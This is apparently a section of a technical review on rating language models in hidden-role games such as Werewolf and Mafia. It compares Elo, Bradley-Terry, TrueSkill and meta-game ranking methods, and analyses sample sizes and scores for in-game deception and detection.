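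## Rating systems: Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill

Win rates are hard to compare when models face different opponents, as they do under an adaptive schedule. A model that wins 60% of its games against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones. Rating systems account for this by adjusting each result for the opponent's strength. Rankings of language models mostly use Elo, Bradley-Terry or TrueSkill. These systems can produce the same order from the same games but different estimates of how certain that order is.

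### Updating after each game or fitting all games together

The original chess system, often called online Elo, changes the ratings after every game:

new R(A) = old R(A) + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, E is the win rate that the old ratings predict for A, and K sets the maximum number of points a rating can change in one game. With K at 32, a common choice, A gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent and 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher. The opponent loses the same number.

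The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve but fits the ratings to all the games at once. A language model with rating R has strength s = 10^(R/400), and A beats B with probability s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). The fitted ratings maximize the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of the observed results.

Suppose A beats B twice and loses once, B beats C twice and loses once, and A never plays C. If p is the probability that A beats B and q the probability that B beats C, the likelihood is

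p²(1 − p) × q²(1 − q)

The first factor is largest when its slope, 2p − 3p², is zero, so p = 2/3. The same calculation gives q = 2/3. A is therefore twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so their strengths are 4, 2 and 1. Each gap is 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 Elo points. A should beat C in four games out of five, although the two have never met.

The order of the six games affects online Elo but not this calculation. In the table, every model's Elo rating starts at 1,000, with K at 32, and the Bradley-Terry ratings are centred on 1,000.

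| Method and order of games | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Elo: A beats B twice, C beats B, B beats C twice, B beats A | 1,013 | 1,008 | 979 |
| Online Elo: B beats C twice, B beats A, A beats B twice, C beats B | 1,021 | 992 | 987 |
| Bradley-Terry, any order | 1,120 | 1,000 | 880 |

Elo rates B almost as high as A if B's three wins come last, and almost as low as C if its three losses come last. The Elo ratings are also much closer together than the Bradley-Terry ratings, because six games with steps of this size can't move them far from the starting value. He and colleagues chose Bradley-Terry because it does not depend on the order of the games and because online Elo would not converge with only six games per pair.

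Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for people because they improve with practice. A language model with fixed parameters does not improve between games, so the extra weight only adds noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that several studies have switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry because of this instability. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps Elo but recomputes it over many random orders of the same comparisons, so that no single order decides the ranking. Fitting Bradley-Terry is simpler when all the results are already available.

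Bradley-Terry also struggles with small samples. If A had won all three games against B, the likelihood would keep rising as A's rating increased, so the best-fitting rating would be infinite. He and colleagues avoid this with regularisation, a penalty that pulls every rating towards the average of 1,000. The pull is stronger when there are fewer games, so their ratings for a single type of game, such as Werewolf, stay closer to 1,000 than the data alone would put them.

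### One number per player

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose A, B and C play 15 games per pair and win 22, 15 and 8 games. The fitted strengths are again 4, 2 and 1, which predict that A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5 and A beats C 12–3. But the totals, and therefore the ratings, would be the same if A beat B 15–0, B beat C 15–0 and C beat A 8–7. The lowest-rated model would then have a winning record against the highest-rated one.

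Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested how well one number per player describes real results in eight datasets. Seven came from games and sports, including chess, Go and tennis, and one came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two language models answered better. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry model. If the model were correct, these terms would improve its fit only by chance, but in all eight datasets the improvement was too large to be chance.

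Elo can still be useful when results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With about 23,000 votes per language model, the test could detect very small departures from Bradley-Terry, but Elo still predicted the next vote slightly better than a method that estimated every pair's win rate separately. The more flexible methods beat all the simple ones only in the card game Hearthstone, which had 27 players and about 4,600 games per player. Flexible methods estimate more quantities, and with few games those estimates are mostly noise. Ten models need only ten ratings but form 45 pairs, so one rating per model is a reasonable choice when each pair has played six or ten games. Tang and colleagues also warn that Elo can put players in the wrong order if the schedule pairs them unevenly, which is a reason to use round-robin tournaments.

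He et al. checked their ratings by comparing each model's results against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the results the ratings predicted. The observed and predicted win rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 comparisons, which supports the overall ranking. However, the check pools 18 different games, so it could easily miss a model that regularly beats a higher-rated one in Werewolf.

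Ratings also depend on how researchers collect the results. *When Elo Lies* (2026) examines language models' Elo ratings on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The same model's rating changed drastically with the choice of contests, the order of its submissions and the randomness of its output. Bradley-Terry would not remove the effect of choosing easier contests or make ratings comparable between two Werewolf tournaments with different rules and player pools. The leader on Clocktower Radio has 1,747 points and the leader in Game Arena's Werewolf tournament has 151, mostly because the two scales have different starting points.

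### Rating the members of a team

Elo and Bradley-Terry describe contests between two players, so they need an extra rule for teams. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, has one built in. It describes each player's skill by a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures uncertainty. In *MINDGAMES*, every agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3.

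TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance in a game is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, which is 25/6 by default. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher total wins. The predicted chance that team 1 beats team 2 is Φ(t), the share of a normal distribution that lies below t, where

t = (sum of μ in team 1 − sum of μ in team 2)/c

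and c² is the sum of σ² + β² over all the players in both teams. If team 1 wins, and draws are impossible, the mean of each of its members rises by

(σ²/c) × φ(t)/Φ(t)

where φ is the height of the normal curve at t. The mean of each member of team 2 falls by the same formula, with that player's own σ. The fraction φ(t)/Φ(t) is close to zero for an expected win and large for a surprising one. Every player's σ also shrinks, because the game has provided some information.

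A team's win or loss mostly changes the ratings of its players with a large σ. If a newcomer with a σ of 8.3 and an established model with a σ of 2 win together, the newcomer gains about 17 times as many points. This is a reasonable way to learn about newcomers, but it doesn't account for what each player did in the game, so an established villager that exposed both werewolves by itself would gain almost nothing.

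OpenSkill, an open-source alternative to TrueSkill, also gives each player's skill a mean and an uncertainty and adds up the skills of a team's members. It uses simpler update formulas, including a version based on Bradley-Terry.

| System | What it estimates | Does the order of games matter? | Strength of a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Elo | One rating per player | Yes | Needs an added rule |
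| Bradley-Terry | One rating per player | No | Needs an added rule |
| TrueSkill | Mean and uncertainty | Yes, but less as σ shrinks | Sum of members |
| OpenSkill | Mean and uncertainty | Yes, but less as σ shrinks | Sum of members |

TrueSkill adds up the ratings of a team's members, so it favours the larger side when the players are equally rated. In a six-player game between two werewolves and four villagers, all of them new, the totals are 50 and 100. With the default settings, TrueSkill gives the village a 98.6% chance of winning. If the village wins, each villager gains 0.1 points. If the werewolves win, each werewolf gains 7.7 points and each villager loses 7.7, which lowers the average rating at the table by 2.6 points. Unless the village wins almost every game, ratings will drift downwards.

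Something like this may have happened in *MINDGAMES*. In the Mafia division with no limit on model size, every agent started at 25 points, but the top three finished with 13.9, 7.8 and 3.2. The low scores could also be due to strong opponents, or to the scoring method, since TrueSkill leaderboards often subtract a multiple of σ from the mean.

The sum also leaves out any effect that teammates have on one another. In Insider, for example, copies of Qwen3-1.7B repeated each other's accusations. To look for such effects, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated each of the 28 possible pairs of their eight models as a single player. One pair beat another when both of its members won and both of the other's members lost. Many of the pairs' ratings were too close to rank with confidence.

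The more likely explanation is that many of the pairs are about equally good. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that missing data contributed, since 368 of the 756 entries in their table of results were empty. But 336 of those entries compare two pairs that share a model, which their definition rules out, so only 32 of the 420 possible entries were empty.

### A term for the side

In their basic form, all four systems count a win as the werewolves the same as a win as the village. Suppose two equally skilled models play 20 games in which the village wins 70% of the time, and model A plays the village in 15 of them. A should win 12 games, or 60%, which puts it 70 Elo points ahead only because it played the village more often.

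Researchers can correct this by adding a term for the side:

chance that the village wins = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R(village) − R(werewolves) + V)/400))

R(village) and R(werewolves) are the ratings of the models on each side, and V is the village's advantage in Elo points. Researchers estimate V together with the ratings. In this example, they correctly get a V of 147 and equal ratings for the two sides.

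Having each pair play both sides equally often also removes the false lead, but it leaves a smaller distortion. If A is truly 100 points better and V is 147, A wins 81% of its games as the village and 43% as the werewolves, or about 62% overall. A fit without the side term would then put A's lead at 85 points instead of 100.

With mixed tables, a constant like this can also correct for the sides' different sizes. More terms could account for the seer's influence or for speaking last, but each added term requires more games to estimate.

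Using the same side term, V, for every model assumes that the side matters equally for all of them. In self-play the two ratings cancel out, so V alone determines the win rate. He and colleagues' self-play results would require a V of 92 for GPT-5-mini, whose village won 63% of games, and −382 for Gemma3-12B, whose village won 10%. The difference is too large to be chance, so one rating per model plus a common V cannot fit these results. He and colleagues instead give each model a separate rating for each side, as does Foaster.

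### Comparisons that share a game

To calculate ratings for team games, He and colleagues turn each game into comparisons between players on opposing sides. A six-player game with two werewolves produces 2 × 4 = 8 comparisons, all won by the same side. They add up the comparisons for each pair of models and resample from these totals 1,000 times to calculate bootstrap confidence intervals. The totals don't record which comparisons came from the same game, so the bootstrap treats all comparisons as independent.

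The design effect is therefore 8, and ignoring it makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If two models each win three of their six games of Werewolf, the margin of error on the win rate is roughly 40 percentage points, whereas 48 independent comparisons would give about 14 points.

The error is slightly smaller for the ratings that combine all six hidden-role games, because some of these games produce only three or four comparisons. Weighting the games by their number of comparisons makes the intervals about 2.5 times as wide. GPT-4o's published interval of 1,100 to 1,131 would then become roughly 1,078 to 1,155. He and colleagues report that 35 of the 45 pairs of models have intervals that don't overlap, but with the wider intervals only about 30 would. The gap between the six strongest models and the four weakest would remain, but GPT-4o would no longer be clearly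 ahead of Gemma3-27B.

The simplest remedy in this format is to count each game once. At a mixed table, one game compares several models, so researchers need to resample whole games, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did. TrueSkill's σ avoids repeated counting because the update uses each team result once, but it measures uncertainty reliably only if the system's other assumptions hold.

Counting comparisons also changes how much each role contributes to the rating. In eight-player Werewolf, each werewolf faces six opponents and each player on the village side faces two. A model is a werewolf in a quarter of its games, but those games supply half of its comparisons. An Elo rating calculated this way therefore weights deception and detection equally, whereas an overall win rate weights detection three times as heavily as deception.

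### The same games with intervals of different widths

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated eight models on the same 31,472 games of Werewolf using three methods: an Elo rating for groups, OpenSkill and their own game-theoretic rating, which measures each model's win rate against selected opponents and roles. All three methods put the models in the same order. The researchers prefer their own method partly because it has narrower intervals and, in their view, separates the models better. The matching order fits the earlier calculation that luck in the assignment of roles hardly matters over this many games.

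The interval widths are hard to compare directly because Elo points and percentage points are different units. For a fairer comparison, the table shows the gap between each pair of neighbouring models divided by the standard error of that gap. These values come from the published ratings and intervals and assume that the two models' errors are independent. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

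| Neighbouring models | Gap in standard errors, Elo | Gap in standard errors, game-theoretic rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
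| Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini | 10.2 | 2.0 |

By this measure, the game-theoretic rating has no general advantage. It separates second place from third, which Elo does not, but Elo separates first from second more clearly and distinguishes GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5. The errors aren't fully independent, so the values near 2 could fall on either side of the threshold. The two methods also measure different things, so they can give different gaps without either being wrong.

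Even on the same scale, a narrower interval isn't necessarily more accurate. A method that gave every model 1,000 points would have intervals of zero width but would be useless for ranking the models. Regularisation can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose A's true win rate against B is 80%, a lead of 241 Elo points, and A wins eight of ten games. The ordinary estimate is 241 points with a margin of error of about 270. A researcher who adds five imaginary wins and five imaginary losses, to pull the estimate towards equality, gets 108 points with a margin of about 95. The new interval is about a third as wide, but its upper end is roughly 200 points, so it excludes the true lead of 241.

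A bootstrap can't reveal this error, because it repeats the same pull in every resample. Researchers can compare methods more fairly by fitting each one to some of the games and scoring its predictions on the rest. Tang and colleagues did something similar by having each system predict every result from the games before it. They penalised each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the actual result. A system that always predicts 50% has an average penalty of 0.693. On the Chatbot Arena votes, all five systems had average penalties between 0.660 and 0.662, so the choice of system made almost no difference to predictive accuracy.

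Readers also need to distinguish small gaps from uncertain ones. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* suggests treating gaps below 50 Elo points as practical ties and gaps of 50 to 150 as moderate. By that rule, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 27-point lead in Werewolf is a practical tie, although it is probably real, given more than 31,000 games. On Clocktower Radio, the leader's advantage over eighth place would count as moderate, although it is within the margin of error.

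## Separate scores for deceiving and for detecting

One rating per model can't show whether a model wins by deceiving others or by catching deceivers. Rating each side separately helps, but a side's win rate can still depend on several skills. In one-day Mafia, the town needs both a detective who speaks up and a villager who can tell who is lying. Costa and Vicente therefore give each model three scores.

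### A formula for one-day Mafia

In this three-player game, the mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the villager decides. If p is the mafia's win rate, the formula is

logit(p) = v(m − d)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of a mafia win, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, and d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows. The villager's skill at detection, v, is its sensitivity to the gap between m and d.

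The formula follows from three assumptions. The log-odds depend only on v and on the gap m − d. The villager votes at random if the gap is zero, and also if v is zero. With x for the gap, the general second-order approximation is

a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx²

This must equal zero for every v when x is zero, so a, b and e are zero. It must also equal zero for every x when v is zero, so c and h are zero. Only gvx remains, and a suitable choice of units makes g equal to 1.

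Suppose the mafioso's score is 0.5 higher than the detective's. The mafia then wins 50% of games if v is 0, 62% if v is 1 and 73% if v is 2. If v is negative, the villager tends to side with the less convincing speaker.

A villager with a high v also makes more mistakes when the mafioso is the better speaker, so a high v is not quite the same as an ability to catch liars. Grok 3 Mini had the highest detection score. When it played both the villager and the mafioso, the town won 98 of 100 games with DeepSeek V3.1 as the detective but only 28 of 100 with Llama 3.1 8B.

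The town's win rate isn't enough to separate v from d if one model plays both town roles. Against a mafioso with an m of zero, a model with a v of 2 and a d of 0.25 wins 62% of games, and so does a model with a v of 0.5 and a d of 1. Costa and Vicente can separate the two skills because they also change the model in one role at a time.

The scores have no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every m and d, or if you double every m and d and halve every v. Costa and Vicente set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. One model's m can therefore be compared with another's d, but m and v have different units. A model can rank higher among deceivers than among detectors, but the formula can't show that it deceives better than it detects in any absolute sense.

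### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente estimated the ten models' 30 scores from 112 of the 140 combinations, predicted the other 28, and repeated this until they had predicted every combination once. The average squared error, or Brier score, was 0.0073, a typical miss of 8.5 percentage points. Their baseline scored 0.0312, a typical miss of 17.7 points.

The paper describes this baseline as always predicting 50%, but with its published win counts, that would score about 0.052. A score of 0.031 matches always predicting the average mafia win rate, 35.4%. That baseline is harder to beat, so the formula does better than the paper's description implies.

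Even a perfect formula would not match the observed win rates exactly, because each comes from only 100 games. This sampling noise adds p(1 − p)/100, or at most 0.0025, to the squared error. So at least 0.0048 of the 0.0073 comes from the formula and its estimated scores, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points. For a new combination of this kind, the formula is about as accurate as playing 40 to 50 games. More games per combination would make the scores more precise but would not remove most of this error.

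The largest errors occur where the formula predicts many mafia wins. Costa and Vicente point out that the second-order approximation is least reliable there, because the gap between mafioso and detective is large. Their test covers 14,000 games, but one model plays at least two of the three roles in every combination. The test therefore includes none of the 720 possible combinations of three different models, which would show whether the scores carry over to mixed tables.

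The scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced a prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words, the new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5 ± 0.2. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the method would work for newer models.

### One rating for each side

He and colleagues use a simpler method that works in longer games, giving each model one rating for the hidden side and one for the majority. Across ten models and six hidden-role games, the two ratings differ by more than 100 Elo points in 37 of 60 cases, with a median gap of 190.

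These gaps are noisy because each rating is based on 27 games. Even if every model were equally good on both sides, and the sides were balanced, chance would produce gaps of more than 100 points in about 17 of the 60 cases. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 185 points, so only about half of the gaps are convincing on their own.

To remove the effect of the rules, He and colleagues subtract the hidden side's advantage under random play from each gap. After this correction, 42 of the 60 gaps exceed 100 points, so the rules don't account for the overall pattern.

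An overall rating averages the two scores, which hides these differences. A model rated 1,200 at deceiving and 1,000 at detecting gets about the same overall rating as a model with the opposite strengths. The average can also depend mostly on one side. In Undercover, most players receive the same secret word and a minority receive a similar one. Ratings range from 815 to 1,521 on the majority side but only from 781 to 995 on the minority side, so a model's overall rank depends mainly on how well it finds the minority.

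Separate ratings need about twice as many games to match the precision of an overall rating, because each one uses only half of a model's games.

### What a win on the hidden side shows

A high rating on the hidden side is weaker evidence of skill at deception than it seems. He et al. played 270 deals of Werewolf with discussion and the same 270 without it. The werewolves won more often without discussion (73% of games) than with it (56%).

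Discussion helps the village because the seer can share what it has learned. Without discussion, the seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. GPT-5-mini's villages won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. In another version, He and colleagues replaced each speech with a private reasoning turn to test whether the villagers had benefited only from thinking before they voted. GPT-5-mini's villages then won 22% of games, so the benefit came from what the players told one another.

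A werewolf's win rate therefore measures how well it limits the benefit that the village gets from talking. Lying is one way to do that, but the village can also fail through its own poor play. In 69.9% of its games as the detective in Costa and Vicente's study, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. A mafioso facing such a detective may win without having to answer an accusation.

In Chameleon, the citizens, who are the majority, often reveal the secret word during the discussion. A Chameleon who gets caught can still win by guessing it. In games where nobody had given the word as a clue, caught Chameleons guessed it 63% of the time if a citizen said it during the discussion and 15% of the time if nobody did. GPT-5-mini's citizens said the word during the discussion in 70% of their games and GPT-4o's in 96%, usually while explaining why someone's clue looked suspicious. Some of their opponents'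 wins came from this mistake and required little deception.

Hidden roles also differ from game to game. Nobody in Undercover knows at first which side they are on, so minority players must infer from the others' descriptions that their own word is the odd one. Only GPT-5-mini then switched to describing the majority's word. Minority players who switched were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word. Switching is a form of deception, but it depends on first inferring the roles correctly. A werewolf knows its side from the start, but a combined hidden-side rating treats the two roles as the same skill.

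Losses can be misleading too. Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of its werewolf votes against its own partner, while GPT-5-mini never did. Voting against a partner can be a clever way to gain trust, but in a model this weak, confusion is more likely. These problems may help explain why Mirakhor found only a weak correlation between winning and deceiving in Among Us.

### Counting votes instead of wins

Each game produces one result but many votes, so the share of villagers' votes that go to werewolves might measure detection with fewer games. In He and colleagues' tournament, this share ranged from 16% for Qwen3-1.7B to 77% for GPT-5-mini. Random voting would give about 40%. Qwen3-1.7B could fall this far below chance partly because votes for dead players counted as wrong.

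GPT-5-mini cast 151 of these votes in 27 games. If the votes were independent, the margin of error on its 77% would be about 7 points. If all the villagers in each game always voted the same way, there would be only 27 independent observations and the margin would be 16 points. The actual margin is probably between these two. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, for example, the 151 votes would be equivalent to about 63 independent ones. Scoring individual votes can therefore reduce the number of games needed, but not in proportion to the number of votes.

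The difference between 16% and 77% is clear on any of these assumptions, but smaller differences, such as those between GPT-4o-mini (67%), Gemma3-27B (65%) and Qwen3-32B (63%), are not. The results also depend heavily on the game. GPT-5-mini's majority-side players voted for a hidden opponent 99% of the time in Undercover but only 27% of the time in Insider, where random voting gives 25%.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, by contrast, consider such measures uninformative and occasionally misleading as evidence of overall skill. In their Werewolf tournament on Game Arena, every model scored about 0.65 for how precisely it identified opponents and close to 1 for successful voting. The tournament had 31,472 games, so a small sample can't explain why the models look so similar. The survival rate of important roles, such as the seer and the werewolves, was also similar, at about 0.5 for most models.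 These measures can mislead because, for example, a seer may help its side by getting killed, or a player may vote against its own judgment to protect its cover.

The results conflict partly because the studies chose different models. He and colleagues tested models ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, whereas Game Arena's eight models all came from leading laboratories. Strong models were also hard to distinguish in He and colleagues' games, where GPT-5-mini voted for a werewolf 77% of the time and GPT-4o 76%.

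Which models play together probably matters as well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that capable models tend to agree on a target during the discussion, so the final vote mostly reflects conformity. Their tables mix different models, so a villager that follows the group gets the same voting record as one that worked out the answer. Players also vote in turn, which makes following easier. In He and colleagues' format, copies of one model fill the whole village, so even a vote that follows the group reflects that model's judgment.

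The two tournaments differ in both models and seating, so their results can't show which matters more. Putting some of He and colleagues' weaker models at mixed tables would help settle this. If their voting accuracy rose to match the stronger players', conformity would be the likely cause.

Researchers can reduce the effect of conformity by asking each player privately whom it suspects, as Bailis and colleagues did after every speech. Private answers also avoid strategic votes, although players still influence one another through the discussion. Polling uses extra tokens but requires no extra games.

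Deception is harder to measure directly than detection. Researchers can count how often villagers fail to vote for a werewolf, but that number depends on the villagers' skill as well as the werewolf's.

### Judging the transcripts

A language model can also read the transcript and guess who was on the hidden side. If it often guesses wrong, the hidden players may have deceived well. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used this method to compare language models with people. They had GPT-4o play 35 games of ten-player Mafia against itself and took 28 similar games between people from an existing dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript and named two suspects.

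The detector named at least one of the mafiosos in 52.3% of the language-model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, but they give no confidence intervals. They also count each game several times, because the detector read it up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on.

| Transcript up to | Detector named a mafioso, language-model games | Detector named a mafioso, human games |
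|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

The overall percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts. If all were independent, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With only 35 and 28 independent games, the margin could be as wide as 25 points. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take about 960 games of each kind, with one transcript per game. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. Relative to random guessing, the difference shrinks from 6 points to about 4. It reverses on day 4, although those samples are tiny.

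Running more games would not settle how to interpret the detector's mistakes. The language models wrote 269 messages per game, compared with 73 for the people, and the models' messages were far longer. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not overwhelm the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could improve accuracy even if the long messages hindered the detector. Kao and colleagues also define everything a mafioso says as a lie, though mafiosos often say true things.

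Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this distinction in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, which analyses 5,404 public statements from 150 twelve-player games of Chinese Werewolf. The main comparison includes only ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers, because seers and other special roles discuss things specific to their roles. Nobody checked whether each statement was true, so the comparison measures language associated with a role.

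The werewolves used slightly more words of both certainty and uncertainty than the villagers. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but this result depended on one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". When Cui and colleagues removed it from their word list, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 on their scale, which is roughly the number of matches per 100 words.

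To test whether the role itself changes a model's language, the researchers gave six models the same public discussion and told them either that they were villagers or that they were werewolves who should speak like villagers. The werewolf instructions increased the use of words expressing certainty by 0.164 on the same scale (interval 0.119 to 0.209). This is good evidence that the instructions affect how models talk, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deception, because the assigned identity and the speaking goal changed together.

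Five language models also tried to tell werewolves from villagers by reading one statement at a time. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each judged 480 statements, but these came from 12 models, which leaves 40 statements per model and a margin of error of about 15 points. The full set is large enough to show that werewolves and villagers talk differently, but 40 statements per model are too few to rank the 12 models by how well they hide their role.

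A classifier can evidently do well by recognising the speaker's role, so high accuracy wouldn't prove that a detector recognises lies. A simple text classifier distinguished the werewolf side from the village side with 85.7% accuracy. A similar classifier reached 89.8% when distinguishing the village's special roles from its ordinary villagers, even though both groups are on the same side. Both figures may be too high because statements from the same game could appear in both the training and test data.

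Researchers can check some statements automatically, because the game program records every role and every night action. A werewolf who claims to be the seer, for example, is lying. Counting such claims would measure outright lying, but it would miss werewolves who mislead others with true statements. It also wouldn't show whether anyone believed the lie, though polling players privately before and after each claim could.

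## Meta-game analysis: ratings that depend on the other players

A model can play exactly as before and still get a different deception score when a new model enters the pool. Meta-game analysis studies this dependence. In a meta-game, each move is a choice of model, and the payoffs come from recorded results. In the simplest version, two meta-players each choose a model, and a payoff table lists the win rate for every pair of choices.

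### A cycle of three models

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of games, B beats model C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. The payoff table gives the win rate of the model in each row.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Each model averages 50% against the other two. If someone enters an identical copy of C under another name, A faces two opponents that usually beat it, and its average falls to 43%. B faces two that it usually beats, and its average rises to 57%. B now leads the ranking, although every model plays as it did before. More games would only make that lead look more certain. Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings shift in the same way, because in a round-robin they follow total wins.

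*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect. Two meta-players each choose a model or a mix of models, and the first one's payoff is the log-odds that its model beats the second's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither meta-player can gain by changing its own mix alone. If several equilibria exist, the method takes the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. A model's rating is its average log-odds of beating a model drawn from that mix.

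In the cycle, the equilibrium gives each model a weight of one third. After the copy of C enters, A and B keep their weights of one third, and the two versions of C get one sixth each. All the ratings stay at zero, which corresponds to a win rate of 50%.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

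When one model beats all the others, the Nash equilibrium puts all its weight on that model, so every rating depends only on results against it. If eight models play 100 games per pair, a model's average win rate uses 700 games. The Nash rating of any model except the leader uses only its 100 games against the leader, so its margin of error is about 2.6 times as wide.

Nash ratings can also jump when a win rate changes slightly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A wins 49.5% of its games against C. The three models form a cycle, and all get a rating of zero. If A's win rate against C were 50.5%, A would get all the weight, and B's rating would fall to the equivalent of an 18% win rate. Distinguishing 50.5% from an even match takes about 78,000 games between A and C, and B's rating depends on the result even though B plays in none of them. Balduzzi and colleagues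 acknowledge these jumps.

### What is known about sample sizes

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker form of stability. If every log-odds in the estimated table is within ε of its true value, no mix of models can beat the estimated equilibrium by more than ε on average. For win rates near 50%, the log-odds from n games has a standard error of about 2/√n. Estimating the log-odds for all 28 pairs of eight models to within 0.2, or about 5 percentage points of win rate, therefore takes about 970 games per pair at 95% confidence. With that many games, the estimated equilibrium is hard to beat, but the individual ratings can still be far off.

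Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, studied the effect of noise on another method, α-Rank, which works for any number of players. It imagines a process that moves between line-ups by replacing one model at a time. A replacement that changes that player's payoff by g happens with probability

η × (1 − e^(−αg))/(1 − e^(−αmg))

Here η is 1 divided by the number of possible single replacements, and m is the size of an imagined population. The parameter α controls how strongly the process favours better models. When α is very large, the process accepts every improvement and rejects every change for the worse. α-Rank orders the line-ups by the long-run share of time the process spends on each. In the three-model cycle, the process spends equal time on all nine line-ups.

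For very large α, Rowland and colleagues prove how many games are enough to recover the ranking exactly. If payoffs are wins and losses, each line-up needs more than

2 × ln(2SK/δ)/Δ²

games, where S is the number of line-ups, K the number of meta-players and δ the accepted risk of an error. Δ is the smallest difference in win rate that any single replacement makes. When one model plays the werewolves and another the village, eight models give 64 line-ups. If every replacement changes the win rate by at least 10 points, each line-up needs about 1,710 games, or 109,000 in all. The theorem does not cover ties, so it does not apply to a pool that contains two copies of a model.

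The guarantee for smaller values of α is of no practical use here because one factor in it exceeds 10²⁰⁰ for 64 line-ups. In simulations with ten soccer-playing agents and with a three-player poker game, reasonably accurate rankings took on the order of 1,000 games per line-up. The soccer agents form 100 line-ups, so ranking them would take about 100,000 games.

Choosing line-ups adaptively can avoid some of those games. Rowland and colleagues stop sampling a comparison once its two confidence intervals no longer overlap, but the stricter versions of their algorithm still used all 100,000 games allowed for the soccer agents. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, choose the line-up expected to reveal most about the final ranking, so they use fewer games on comparisons that hardly affect it.

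*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) ranks models with election rules, treating each model as a candidate and each recorded comparison as a vote for the model that did better. Copeland's method gives a model one point for every rival it beats in a majority of comparisons and half a point for a tie. Adding a copy of a model can change the ranking. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each has one point, but adding a second C gives B two points, each C one and a half, and A one. Ranked Pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman designed it to be unaffected by copied candidates.

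Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a sufficient sample size for Copeland's method. If every true win rate is at least d away from 50%, ln(28/0.05)/(2d²) independent comparisons per pair are enough to identify the majority winner in all 28 pairs with 95% confidence. The table compares the methods for eight models.

| Method | What the games guarantee, with 95% confidence | Games per pair or line-up | Games in all |
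|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | No mix beats the estimated equilibrium by more than 0.2 in log-odds | 970 per pair | 27,000 |
| α-Rank, very large α | The exact ranking, if every replacement matters by 5 points or more | 6,830 per line-up | 437,000 |
| Copeland's method | The exact scores, if every win rate is 5 points or more from 50% | 1,270 per pair | 35,400 |

All of these totals are for contests between two models. Each is larger than any tournament of hidden-role games to date, except the first, which Game Arena exceeded with 31,472 games of Werewolf. But Game Arena mixed different models within a game, which makes the payoff table far larger.

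### The table for eight-player Werewolf

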